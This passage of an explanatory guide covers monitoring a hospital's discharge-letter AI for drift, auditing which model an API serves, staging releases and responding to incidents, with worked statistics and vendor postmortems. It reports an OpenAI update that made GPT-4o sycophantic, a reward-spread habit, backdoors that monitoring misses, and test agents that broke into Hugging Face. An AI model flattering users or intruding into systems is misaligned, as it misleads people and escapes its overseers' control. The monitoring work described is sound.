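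After any change to the model, filter, system prompt, tools or document sources, the firm would rerun the saved attacks. It would then give the testers perhaps another 20 hours to find new ones, because a fix can block the saved attacks but not slight variations of them.

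## Measuring drift in inputs and behaviour

The discharge assistant's inputs, the right answers and the model's responses can all drift, and each kind of drift needs a different measurement. The inputs would change, for example, if the hospital group opened a ward for elderly patients with long medicine lists. Researchers often call a change in inputs "data drift" and a change in the right answers "concept drift".

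| What changes | How to measure it | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compare recent requests with those from a reference month | Software firm, which sees every request |
| Right answers | Have clinicians judge recent drafts by current guidance | Hospital group, which knows the guidance and what happened to patients |
| Model's responses | Rerun the same test prompts and compare the results | Anyone who can send requests, though only the operator has a record of its own changes |

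A firm needs to rerun test prompts to detect a switch to a quantized model, and monitor requests to detect the new ward. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in hospital laboratories, similarly separates suppliers' model updates from local changes such as new analysers, because they may need different checks.

An unchanged model can also become unreliable when the patient population changes. According to *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a widely used sepsis-prediction algorithm produced more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and the extra alerts probably disrupted care.

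Changes in the right answers are the hardest to detect automatically, because the requests and drafts may look the same as before. *AEGIS*, a monitoring system for medical AI, can detect a model doing worse while its inputs stay stable. That suggests concept drift, but confirming it takes records of what the right answers turned out to be. Routine monitoring, like benchmarks, misses most backdoors.

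### The population stability index

Lenders use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current loan applicants resemble the people whose data they used to build a credit-scoring model. They sort both groups into the same categories and calculate:

PSI = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose that 50% of the assistant's requests used to come from general medicine, 30% from surgery and 20% from elderly care, and that the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%:

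General medicine: (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50) = 0.022

Surgery: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.30) = 0

Elderly care: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.041

PSI ≈ 0.063

By a customary rule, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, and one above 0.25 means a substantial change. These thresholds are only conventions. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites work showing that, when nothing has changed, a rescaled PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for judging how large a difference chance can produce. With three categories, chance alone gives a PSI above 5.99 × (1/n + 1/m) about 5% of the time, where n and m are the numbers of requests in the two samples:

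| Requests in each sample | PSI that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.060 |
| 40,000 | 0.0003 |

A PSI of 0.063 is not unusual when each sample has 50 requests, but it is certainly a real change when each has a full day's traffic, even though it is too small to count as one under the customary rule.

A real change isn't necessarily harmful, so the software firm also needs to know how well the assistant handles each category. If it makes a serious error in 1% of elderly-care letters and 0.1% of the others, the shift in shares would increase faulty drafts from 112 to 148 a day. The firm should base its threshold on how many extra faulty drafts it will accept before investigating.

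The formula also gives an infinite result if a category is empty in one sample but not in the other, so the firm has to merge very rare categories.

### Comparing free text

The index can't detect changes within a category, such as doctors adopting new abbreviations. To look for these, the firm can convert each note into a vector, called an embedding, and run a two-sample test on the old and new embeddings. One common test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

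MMD² = average similarity among old notes + average similarity among new notes − 2 × average similarity between old and new notes

If the notes haven't changed, the result should be close to zero. Suppose the three averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, which gives a result of 0.06. Software then pools all the notes, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the result, perhaps 1,000 times. If only four of the 1,000 splits give 0.06 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

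*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends tests of this kind, but warns that longer embeddings need larger samples and can make real changes harder to detect. It leaves generative models to future work. The test also can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one, such as a new heading on every note.

Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If the firm runs independent tests on 20 features at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 64% chance of at least one alarm. *AEGIS* uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests.

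A clinical laboratory reduced false alarms another way, by counting drift only if at least five samples from one day deviated in the same direction. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes six months of checking the inputs to the laboratory's system, which looks for remaining leukaemia cells after treatment. Of 874 samples, 26 (3%) triggered an alert, but the threshold for drift was never met. Most of the alerts came from unusual individual samples. The rule kept the workload small, but there was no known case of drift to test whether it would detect one.

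### How many drafts people must check

To find out whether the drafts are getting worse, clinicians have to check some of them. Suppose the share with a serious error of any kind rises from 2% to 3%. The number of drafts they must check before and after the change is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change (80% power).

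n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 3,820

At 200 checks a day, each period takes about 19 days. During the 19 days after the change, the assistant would produce about 7,600 more faulty drafts than before. Rarer errors take longer to detect. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% in the share of drafts that omit a medicine, clinicians would need about 23,500 checks per period, making each period nearly four months long.

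A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart can be faster because it adds up evidence every day instead of waiting for a period to end. Its running total is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of serious errors found on day t, and k is a reference value. Clinicians would expect to find four errors a day at a 2% error rate and six at 3%, so the firm could set k to five and raise an alarm when the total reaches ten. If they found 7, 4, 8, 6, 9 and 6 errors on six successive days, the total would be 2, 1, 4, 5, 9 and then 10, which would trigger the alarm on the sixth day.

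With these settings, a sudden rise to 3% would trigger the alarm after about ten days on average. If the rate stayed at 2%, a false alarm would occur about once every 460 days. The firm should first collect several weeks of results to give the chart a reliable baseline. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021), which uses the same kind of chart in astronomy, explains the usual way to set it up. The designer chooses an acceptable average time between false alarms, then adjusts the alarm level until the chart achieves it.

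*KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off by introducing a shift into 48 monitoring runs on models that predict disease risk:

| Alarm level, in standard deviations | Shifts detected | Median delay, in monitoring periods | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 0 | 11 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2 | 3 |

Doubling the alarm level removed most of the false alarms, but it also missed three more shifts. Those three shifts could matter more than the eight runs with false alarms if they caused enough harm.

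### Rerunning a fixed set of prompts

Clinicians' checks of live drafts can detect all three kinds of drift, but they don't show which one has occurred. To isolate changes in the model, the firm can keep a fixed set of test records and have the assistant draft letters from them every day, with the same instructions and settings.

*RADE* (2026) proposes comparing two versions of a system by the share of test prompts for which the type of outcome changes. If the assistant drafted letters for all 500 test records last week but now refuses 15 of them, the score is 3%. This measure would miss a letter that now omits an allergy, because the assistant still produced a letter. The firm should therefore also list the medicines and allergies that each test letter must contain, and check for them automatically.

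Some differences between runs are only noise. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gave two models the same prompts 20 or 30 times to measure how much the answers vary under ordinary conditions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, turned this idea into a method for calibrating a test set:

1. Run the test twice on the same model. The average difference should be zero, and its spread shows how much variation is noise.
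2. Run it on models with deliberately induced changes of known strength, to find the smallest change it can detect.
3. When it detects nothing, report how large a change it could have missed.

For the hospital, if all 500 test letters are correct, the true error rate on such records could still be about 0.6%.

Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice containing different shares of harmful examples. The resulting drift affected only some kinds of behaviour, so a single score across all the questions would have missed it. One model could reason in text before answering. Its answers looked normal with reasoning switched on, even when three-quarters of the training examples were harmful, but with reasoning switched off they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An operator that shortens reasoning to save money could therefore expose a problem that earlier tests had missed,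 so it should test every setting it might use. These results come from deliberate fine-tuning, and an ordinary update might have different effects.

Studies of deployed models have found both drift and stability. Wiese (2026), in *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, sent the same 240 prompts to three services every week for ten weeks, and three people rated the answers without knowing which model produced them. One service stayed stable, one improved and one became noticeably worse around week six. The study doesn't name the services, so outsiders can't compare the dates with known updates, and Wiese cautions that the design can't show what caused the changes. *AI in respiratory care* found no trend when researchers put fixed clinical questions to six chatbots every day for a week, but a week is too short to rule out slower or less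 frequent changes.

Two medical studies compared GPT-4's answers over longer periods. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites one in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers to a radiology exam when researchers repeated the exam several months later. Without two runs on the same day, that figure can't show how much of the change was drift rather than ordinary variation between runs. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, GPT-4 judged patients' outcomes in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025. Its agreement with the reference judgements changed significantly, as did the shares of positive and negative cases it classified correctly.

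The content of the test set matters as much as the schedule. In *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare*, Harada (2026) gave ChatGPT pairs of items, such as steel, marshmallow and death, and asked which would be harder as a solid. It gave the same answer for all 64 repeated pairs, so the test is repeatable. But Harada ran it in only one session and doesn't claim that it detects drift. The comparisons also don't test clinical accuracy, so a discharge assistant could get them all right and still omit a blood thinner.

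### Changed behaviour and lost ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of drift in a commercial language model. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

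The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had confused changed behaviour with lost ability. The paper's first version tested only prime numbers, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite", without working anything out in either case. The 84% and 51% come from a later version that also tested composite numbers. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on an even mix of the two.

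Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a change in behaviour, with GPT-4 becoming less likely to reason step by step when asked. The objection is right about what the scores can prove, but the customer has a problem either way. If an update makes the assistant put the medicines in a different format, the hospital's software may fail to read them even though the model is as capable as before. The firm may be able to correct changed behaviour by rewriting its instructions, while lost ability may require a different model.

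### Automated graders

The firm can reduce the wait for human checks by using a second language model to grade every draft. Suppose this grader catches 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of good drafts:

At a 2% error rate: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7% of drafts flagged

At a 3% error rate: 0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 7.55% of drafts flagged

Detecting this difference takes about 14,400 graded drafts per period, which is less than half a day's output. But if an update raised the grader's false-positive rate from 5% to 6%, the grader would flag 7.7% of drafts even though the true error rate was still 2%, and the firm would think the assistant had got worse.

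Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared five pairs of model versions as essay graders and found that changing the version shifted the scores in every pair, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest took about 100 essays to detect. Staying on one version isn't a permanent solution, because one of the graders became unavailable during the study when its provider restricted access.

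Comparing average scores can miss drift. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested three upgrades on a fixed set of research proposals. In one case, 93% of the scores were the same number, and the upgrade changed 59% of the proposals selected for the top 30%. A firm that used such a grader to pick the worst letters for review would send clinicians a very different set after the upgrade.

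*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the grader or the product has changed. People label a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and the current grader regularly rescores them. Because the anchors never change, a shift in their scores suggests that the grader has changed. If scores fall on new material but not on the anchors, the product is more likely the cause. After a product alarm, the method waits briefly before assigning a cause, in case the anchor scores are about to shift too.

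Many teams compare recent scores with a baseline after every new result, using a 5% significance test each time. Li shows that this procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed, because each comparison is another chance of one. Li instead used a test designed for continuous checking. It correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs after a change of grading model, and in 110 of 120 runs after a change to stricter grading instructions. The results are encouraging, but they come from one researcher's preprint and two datasets. If the product and the grader change at about the same time, the method attributes the change only to the grader.

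Anchors also can't reveal every problem with a grader. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can agree less with people on new kinds of cases. A grader that works well on surgical letters might do badly on letters from the new elderly-care ward. Wiese addressed a related problem by comparing the grader with people on 30 prompts each week and correcting its bias towards answers in a particular position. The grader's agreement with people, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from between 0.38 and 0.52 to between 0.59 and 0.68, which is a clear improvement but still far too low for it to replace human judgement.

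At the hospital group, the grader could rescore 100 anchor letters every day without taking up clinicians' time. Clinicians would still check 200 new drafts, and the firm would use the results to update its estimates of the grader's mistakes. When clinical guidance changed, the clinicians would also have to relabel any affected anchors.

### Which model is the API serving?

If the test letters suddenly change, the firm may suspect that the platform operator has replaced the model. An operator can save money by quietly serving a quantized copy or a cheaper model under the same name.

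*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether an API serves the same model as a trusted copy. The auditor sends the same prompts to both and compares the answers using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), where the similarity between two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. With about ten answers to each prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking.

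The researchers then audited 31 endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models through one of nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. An operator may have implemented a setting incorrectly, so a difference doesn't prove deception. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, and says that the researchers shared nothing with the audited companies before publication.

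Later researchers found weaknesses in the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's power against quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than guessing at that significance level. Differences in serving software could also produce false results. *CertClaim* (2026) explains that many tests compare an API with the claimed model in one reference configuration, so an honest provider that changes its deployment can look as if it has substituted another model.

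*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for legitimate differences. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. If an operator sends one request in ten to another model, the other model's answers should stand out.

On 26 endpoints that the company believed were serving the claimed model, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, it had no chance of detecting the substitution, because the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's platform with default settings. The test needs a copy of the claimed model's weights. Two earlier tests, including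 the one by Gao and colleagues, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the company's comparison. The company adapted those tests itself, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison.

For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses rather than the text it writes. It rejected all 630 substituted pairs it tested, but *CertClaim* warns that a legitimate change to the system prompt could also alter those choices.

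The risk is greater when a customer buys access through an unofficial reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 such services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. The study audited three of them and found widespread differences from the official APIs, as well as evidence that some endpoints served a different model from the one they advertised.

A customer without a trusted copy can still look for changes over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and compared each day's averages with the previous day's. At GPT-4.1's prices, this hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

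The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected models with published weights. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, though one added that it made changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or how many others the method missed. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the working endpoints the researchers checked on one popular gateway returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies low-cost monitoring for APIs that return only text.

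The software firm can check its own tuned model more directly, by asking the operator for the log of which signed file each server loaded. It should still run the test letters every day, because changes to the serving software or default settings can alter the drafts even when the model file stays the same.

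## Changing a live model without breaking what depends on it

Operators cause much of the drift that their customers measure. At the hospital group, an operator's change could affect a discharge letter in any of these ways:

| Change | Possible effect on a letter |
|---|---|
| New weights | The model lists medicines by brand name instead of generic name |
| System prompt | An instruction to be brief removes the follow-up advice |
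| Safety filter | The platform blocks letters that mention opioids |
| Compression | A quantized copy confuses similar doses more often |
| Serving software | A fault in the code that picks tokens inserts a wrong word |
| Hardware routing | Some requests reach machines with different settings |

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of updates that went wrong, including what their tests missed. Outsiders can't check the causes or traffic figures in these accounts.

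### A ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that by Sunday staff could see the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed its system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

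The update had passed its tests before release. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

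The A/B test was a poor check on this update. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up marks. If people tend to approve of flattery, the training encourages it and the test then scores it as an improvement.

OpenAI said it would now test for sycophancy before each release, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good, and announce small updates as well as large ones.

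### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers to some users although nobody had changed the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults:

| Fault | Began | Known reach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | August 5 | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, rising to 16% in the worst hour on August 31 | Fix deployed from September 4 |
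| A wrong setting put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | August 25 | Three models on Anthropic's own API | Rollback on September 2 |
| New code for picking tokens exposed a compiler bug | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollbacks from September 4 |

The routing fault became much worse on August 29, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. The fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% through Google's.

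The compiler bug had been there for months. In 2024, engineers noticed that the list of candidate tokens sometimes left out the most probable one. Parts of the calculation ran at different levels of precision and so produced different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also hidden a second fault, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain models and certain numbers of simultaneous requests, so the same prompt could work once and then fail.

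Anthropic's benchmarks missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still reaches the right answer. Engineers could read only some conversations because of privacy rules, and had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes.

A fault like the first one would barely change averages across all traffic. Suppose 0.8% of the hospital's requests went to the wrong servers, and the rate of serious errors there was 10% instead of 2%. The overall rate would rise only from 2% to 2.064%. Detecting that rise would take about 760,000 drafts before the change and as many after it, by the formula used earlier for clinicians' checks. Comparing the wrong servers with the right ones would take about 135 drafts from each group. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

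### Faults and trade-offs in 2026

Users complained about Claude Code again the following spring. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the complaints on April 14, nine days before the company explained them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in the software around the model:

- On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed this after 34 days because users preferred better answers.
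- On March 26, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful. The fix took 15 days.
- On April 16, it added strict word limits to the system prompt. Engineers removed them four days later, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and internal use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only after an hour of inactivity, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. The word limits had passed several weeks of testing, but the tests were too narrow. Anthropic says that more of its staff will now use the public version, and that it will test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model. The problems did not affect developers who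 called the models directly through the API.

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex, its own coding agent. The usual product metrics had shown no sign of trouble, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large cause. The team tested each type of hardware and removed some older machines that performed slightly worse. The team also found a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. To make the search manageable, the engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. Sixty such switches allow about a billion billion combinations, too many to test.

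A change can also spread from one model version to the next without failing any test. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins. Training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had rewarded metaphors about creatures, and the habit spread to answers that didn't use that personality. OpenAI found the source by breaking the figures down by personality. "Nerdy" answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so these were about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. A habit of leaving out a medicine could spread in the same way and would be much harder to notice.

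Companies sometimes release an update even though their tests show that it performs worse in some ways. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a version of GPT-6 Luna that wrote shorter answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that it made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. The new version's score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8. OpenAI published these results the same day, which is better than leaving customers to discover them. An operator may reasonably accept more errors in exchange for shorter answers in a general chatbot, but a hospital might not, so customers need to set their own pass marks.

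### A release procedure

**Every release should have one version number** that covers the weights, system prompt, filters, serving software, sampling settings and hardware type. If engineers number only the weights, they can't reconstruct what was running when a letter went wrong. The tests need version numbers too. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected health scores it had published for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

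**Engineers should test the new release against the old one.** Both should get the same inputs on the same day, with separate scores for each kind of task and customer. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a useful example, with separate headings for prompt injection, health, hallucinations and cases that users had flagged. Engineers should test the complete release as well as each change in it, because the GPT-4o changes had each looked beneficial on their own. Expert testers need the authority to stop a release even if they can't yet express their objection as a score.

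A canary release exposes a small share of traffic to the new version. Software should choose the requests at random. Comparing one hospital with another, for example, would confuse the effect of the new version with differences between their patients. The trial also has to last long enough for slow faults to appear. A 30-minute trial would have missed the Claude Code bug, which appeared only after an hour of inactivity. Errors in a model's output are harder to notice than crashes. A letter that omits a medicine still arrives normally, whereas users saw rejected requests and failed logins when a configuration change at OpenAI overloaded part of its infrastructure.

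**A team should set its stopping thresholds before the trial begins.** Once it has finished an update and announced a date, it has reasons to explain away a bad result.

**Operators should keep the old release ready.** During a small trial, the old version still serves most customers. The risk increases when the new version takes all the traffic and the operator wants to reuse the old one's machines. If a rollback at the hospital group took 24 hours, as GPT-4o's did, a faulty version would write another 40,000 letters with all the traffic, or 4,000 with a tenth of it. Engineers should practise rolling back the prompts, filters and settings along with the model, because an emergency rollback relies on the same preparations and leaves less time to think. In one incident, OpenAI restored service by reversing a configuration update, but a separate bug in its deployment system then contributed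 to a second disruption.

### Deciding whether to release Discharge 2.0

Suppose the platform operator is retiring the base model under the hospital's assistant. The software firm fine-tunes a newer base model and calls the result Discharge 2.0. The current version makes a serious error in 2% of letters and omits a medicine in 0.1%. Before starting, the firm and the hospital agree on these rules:

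| Stage | Letters from the new version | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | 500 test letters; none reach patients | Any letter omits a required medicine or allergy |
| Silent trial | 4,000 copies of real requests; clinicians see only the old version's drafts | The new version omits medicines in more letters than the old one |
| 0.5% of traffic | 200 a day for five days; clinicians read all of them | 30 serious errors |
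| 10% of traffic | 4,000 a day for five days; software compares every letter with the patient's record | 30 confirmed omissions in total, or three at one clinic |
| All traffic | 40,000 a day; old version on standby for 30 days | The usual drift alarms |

At 0.5% of traffic, the firm would expect 20 serious errors in 1,000 letters if the new version were as good as the old one. It would count 30 or more by chance only about 2% of the time. If the true error rate had doubled to 4%, the rule would stop the release about 96% of the time. The rule would miss a rise to 3% about half the time, so this stage protects against large deteriorations, not small ones. The firm can stop the release as soon as it counts the thirtieth error. Checking the running count every day doesn't create extra false alarms, because the count never goes down.

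The 10% stage produces 20,000 letters, and the firm would again expect 20 omissions. The limit of 30 therefore gives almost the same odds, this time of catching a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. The rule for single clinics is meant to catch local faults. Each of the 200 clinics would contribute about 100 letters, and there is about a 3% chance that any of them would reach three omissions by accident. Together, the three numerical limits in the live trial would wrongly stop a sound release about 7% of the time, which is acceptable because the old version is still available.

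Suppose the new version passes the first two stages and makes 24 serious errors in 1,000 letters at the third. That is below the limit, so the trial continues, although the true rate could be between about 1.6% and 3.6%. At 10% of traffic, software finds 17 confirmed omissions, fewer than expected, but four of them are at one clinic.

The firm stops the release and sends all requests back to the old version. Engineers find that the clinic lists its medicines in a two-column table and the new base model sometimes skips the second column. They change the software that prepares the table. The corrected system is a new release, so it starts again with the fixed test instead of resuming at 10%.

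If the parties had not written down the rule for single clinics, someone could have correctly pointed out that 17 omissions was better than the old version's average, even though patients at that clinic would have been at 40 times the usual risk.

### Pinning a version and planning for its retirement

Customers can avoid some surprises by pinning a version, which means naming an exact release in each request instead of a general model name. The operator then serves that release until retiring it. Without pinning, the model can change often. According to OpenAI, free ChatGPT users got new models in March and May 2026, another in August and two more in October.

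A product name may not identify a version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that in August the names GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna referred to new models in ChatGPT but to July's models in Codex. The firm should therefore record a dated identifier and ask the operator what it covers. Pinning a version usually fixes the weights and little else. For example, pinning Sonnet 4 would not have protected a customer from Anthropic's routing fault.

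A customer that pins a model also misses improvements. *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the October 7 versions of GPT-6 resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Luna's score fell from 0.927 to 0.734 on a test of whether the model avoids making under-18s emotionally dependent on it. The customer can't take one change without the other, so it has to decide which matters more for its users.

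Eventually the operator retires the pinned model. In 2025, the published notice terms differed considerably:

| Platform | Notice before retiring a generally available model (2025 terms) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days |
| Azure OpenAI | At least 60 days |
| Amazon Bedrock | At least six months |

OpenAI listed shutdown dates for individual models on its web pages. Operators can revise these pages, so the firm should write the notice period into its contract instead of relying on a link.

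Sixty days is tight for the hospital. If tuning and testing take three weeks and the live trial takes two, one attempt lasts 35 days. A release that fails near the end and has to start again would take 70 days. The firm should ask for six months and begin work on a replacement as soon as the operator announces a date.

Retirement notices don't cover new filters, compression or serving software. The contract should require perhaps 30 days' warning of planned changes that could alter outputs, and give customers a chance to test them first. It should let the operator make urgent security fixes immediately if the operator tells customers what changed the same day. Status pages may not give enough detail. The first message in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected API services but no symptoms, so a customer would have had to run its own tests to see whether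 its work was affected. Test results can also come late. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's handling of users in distress on October 3, 2025, and published its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) 24 days later.

### Medical devices and a model that belongs to someone else

In the US, the manufacturer of a medical device usually needs new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that developers expect to retrain regularly. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe certain changes in advance. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, as long as it follows the plan. Congress put this into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

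The discharge assistant probably isn't a device, but if it were, the firm's plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain every six months on new letters from the same hospital group, for the same use |
| Modification protocol | How the firm chooses data, retrains, tests, releases and informs users, including the limits for stopping |
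| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of retraining, such as worse letters at one clinic, and how the tests limit those risks |

Retraining on recent letters suits such a plan because the firm controls the data, the method and the tests. Moving to a different company's next base model is a poor fit, because the FDA expects the plan to describe specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and the firm can't describe a model that its provider hasn't built yet. The firm should expect to need a new application for that change, and should allow time for it when negotiating the notice period. The plan also wouldn't cover an unannounced change to the platform's filter.

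The firm can therefore promise the hospital only what it controls or what the operator has promised it. It can promise never to switch to a new version that has failed the agreed tests, to pass on the operator's notices within two working days, and to run the test letters every morning. It can't promise that the base model will remain available or that the serving software will stay the same, unless the operator has guaranteed this in their contract.

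Running a model with published weights on rented machines would give the firm more control, since no provider could withdraw its copy. But a small company might run the serving software and monitoring worse than the operator does. Either way, the hospital needs a way to work without the assistant. If the morning test fails and no earlier version passes, the firm switches the assistant off and clinicians write the letters themselves.

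## Responding to an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's failure or compromise causes harm or nearly does. A failed morning test can be the first sign of one. Security teams usually divide the response into phases: prepare, detect, classify, contain, remove the cause, recover and learn. They write a playbook for each likely kind of incident, listing the steps and who takes them.

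NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, used to describe a cycle of four phases. Revision 3, from April 2025, organizes the work under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. This helps managers make incident response part of everyday risk management, but the guide covers computer systems in general and has no steps for handling a poisoned model. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is specific to AI. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, issued a guide to generative AI incidents the same year.

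CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025) argues that traditional playbooks don't fit AI systems, which range from assistants to agents that need no human supervision. That range matters most for containment, because an agent may keep acting while people investigate it, whereas a drafting assistant does nothing between requests.

The July 2026 agenda from RAND and Irregular suggests that good playbooks are still scarce. Gekker and colleagues rank developing them third among projects for cost-effectiveness, but outside the top ten for importance. Their formula implies that the work is fairly easy or that few people are doing it. They call for playbooks that fit AI supply chains, where several companies may have to respond together.

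That same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Both companies have published accounts of how they responded, which makes the break-in one of the best-documented AI incidents.

### Preparing

The parties should decide in advance who can stop the system and who can restart it. In the hospital group's case, any on-call engineer at the software firm should be able to stop a release without asking permission. Restarting it should require agreement from one named person at the firm and one at the hospital. The rule for restarting is stricter because an unwise restart could harm patients, while an unnecessary stop means that clinicians write some letters by hand.

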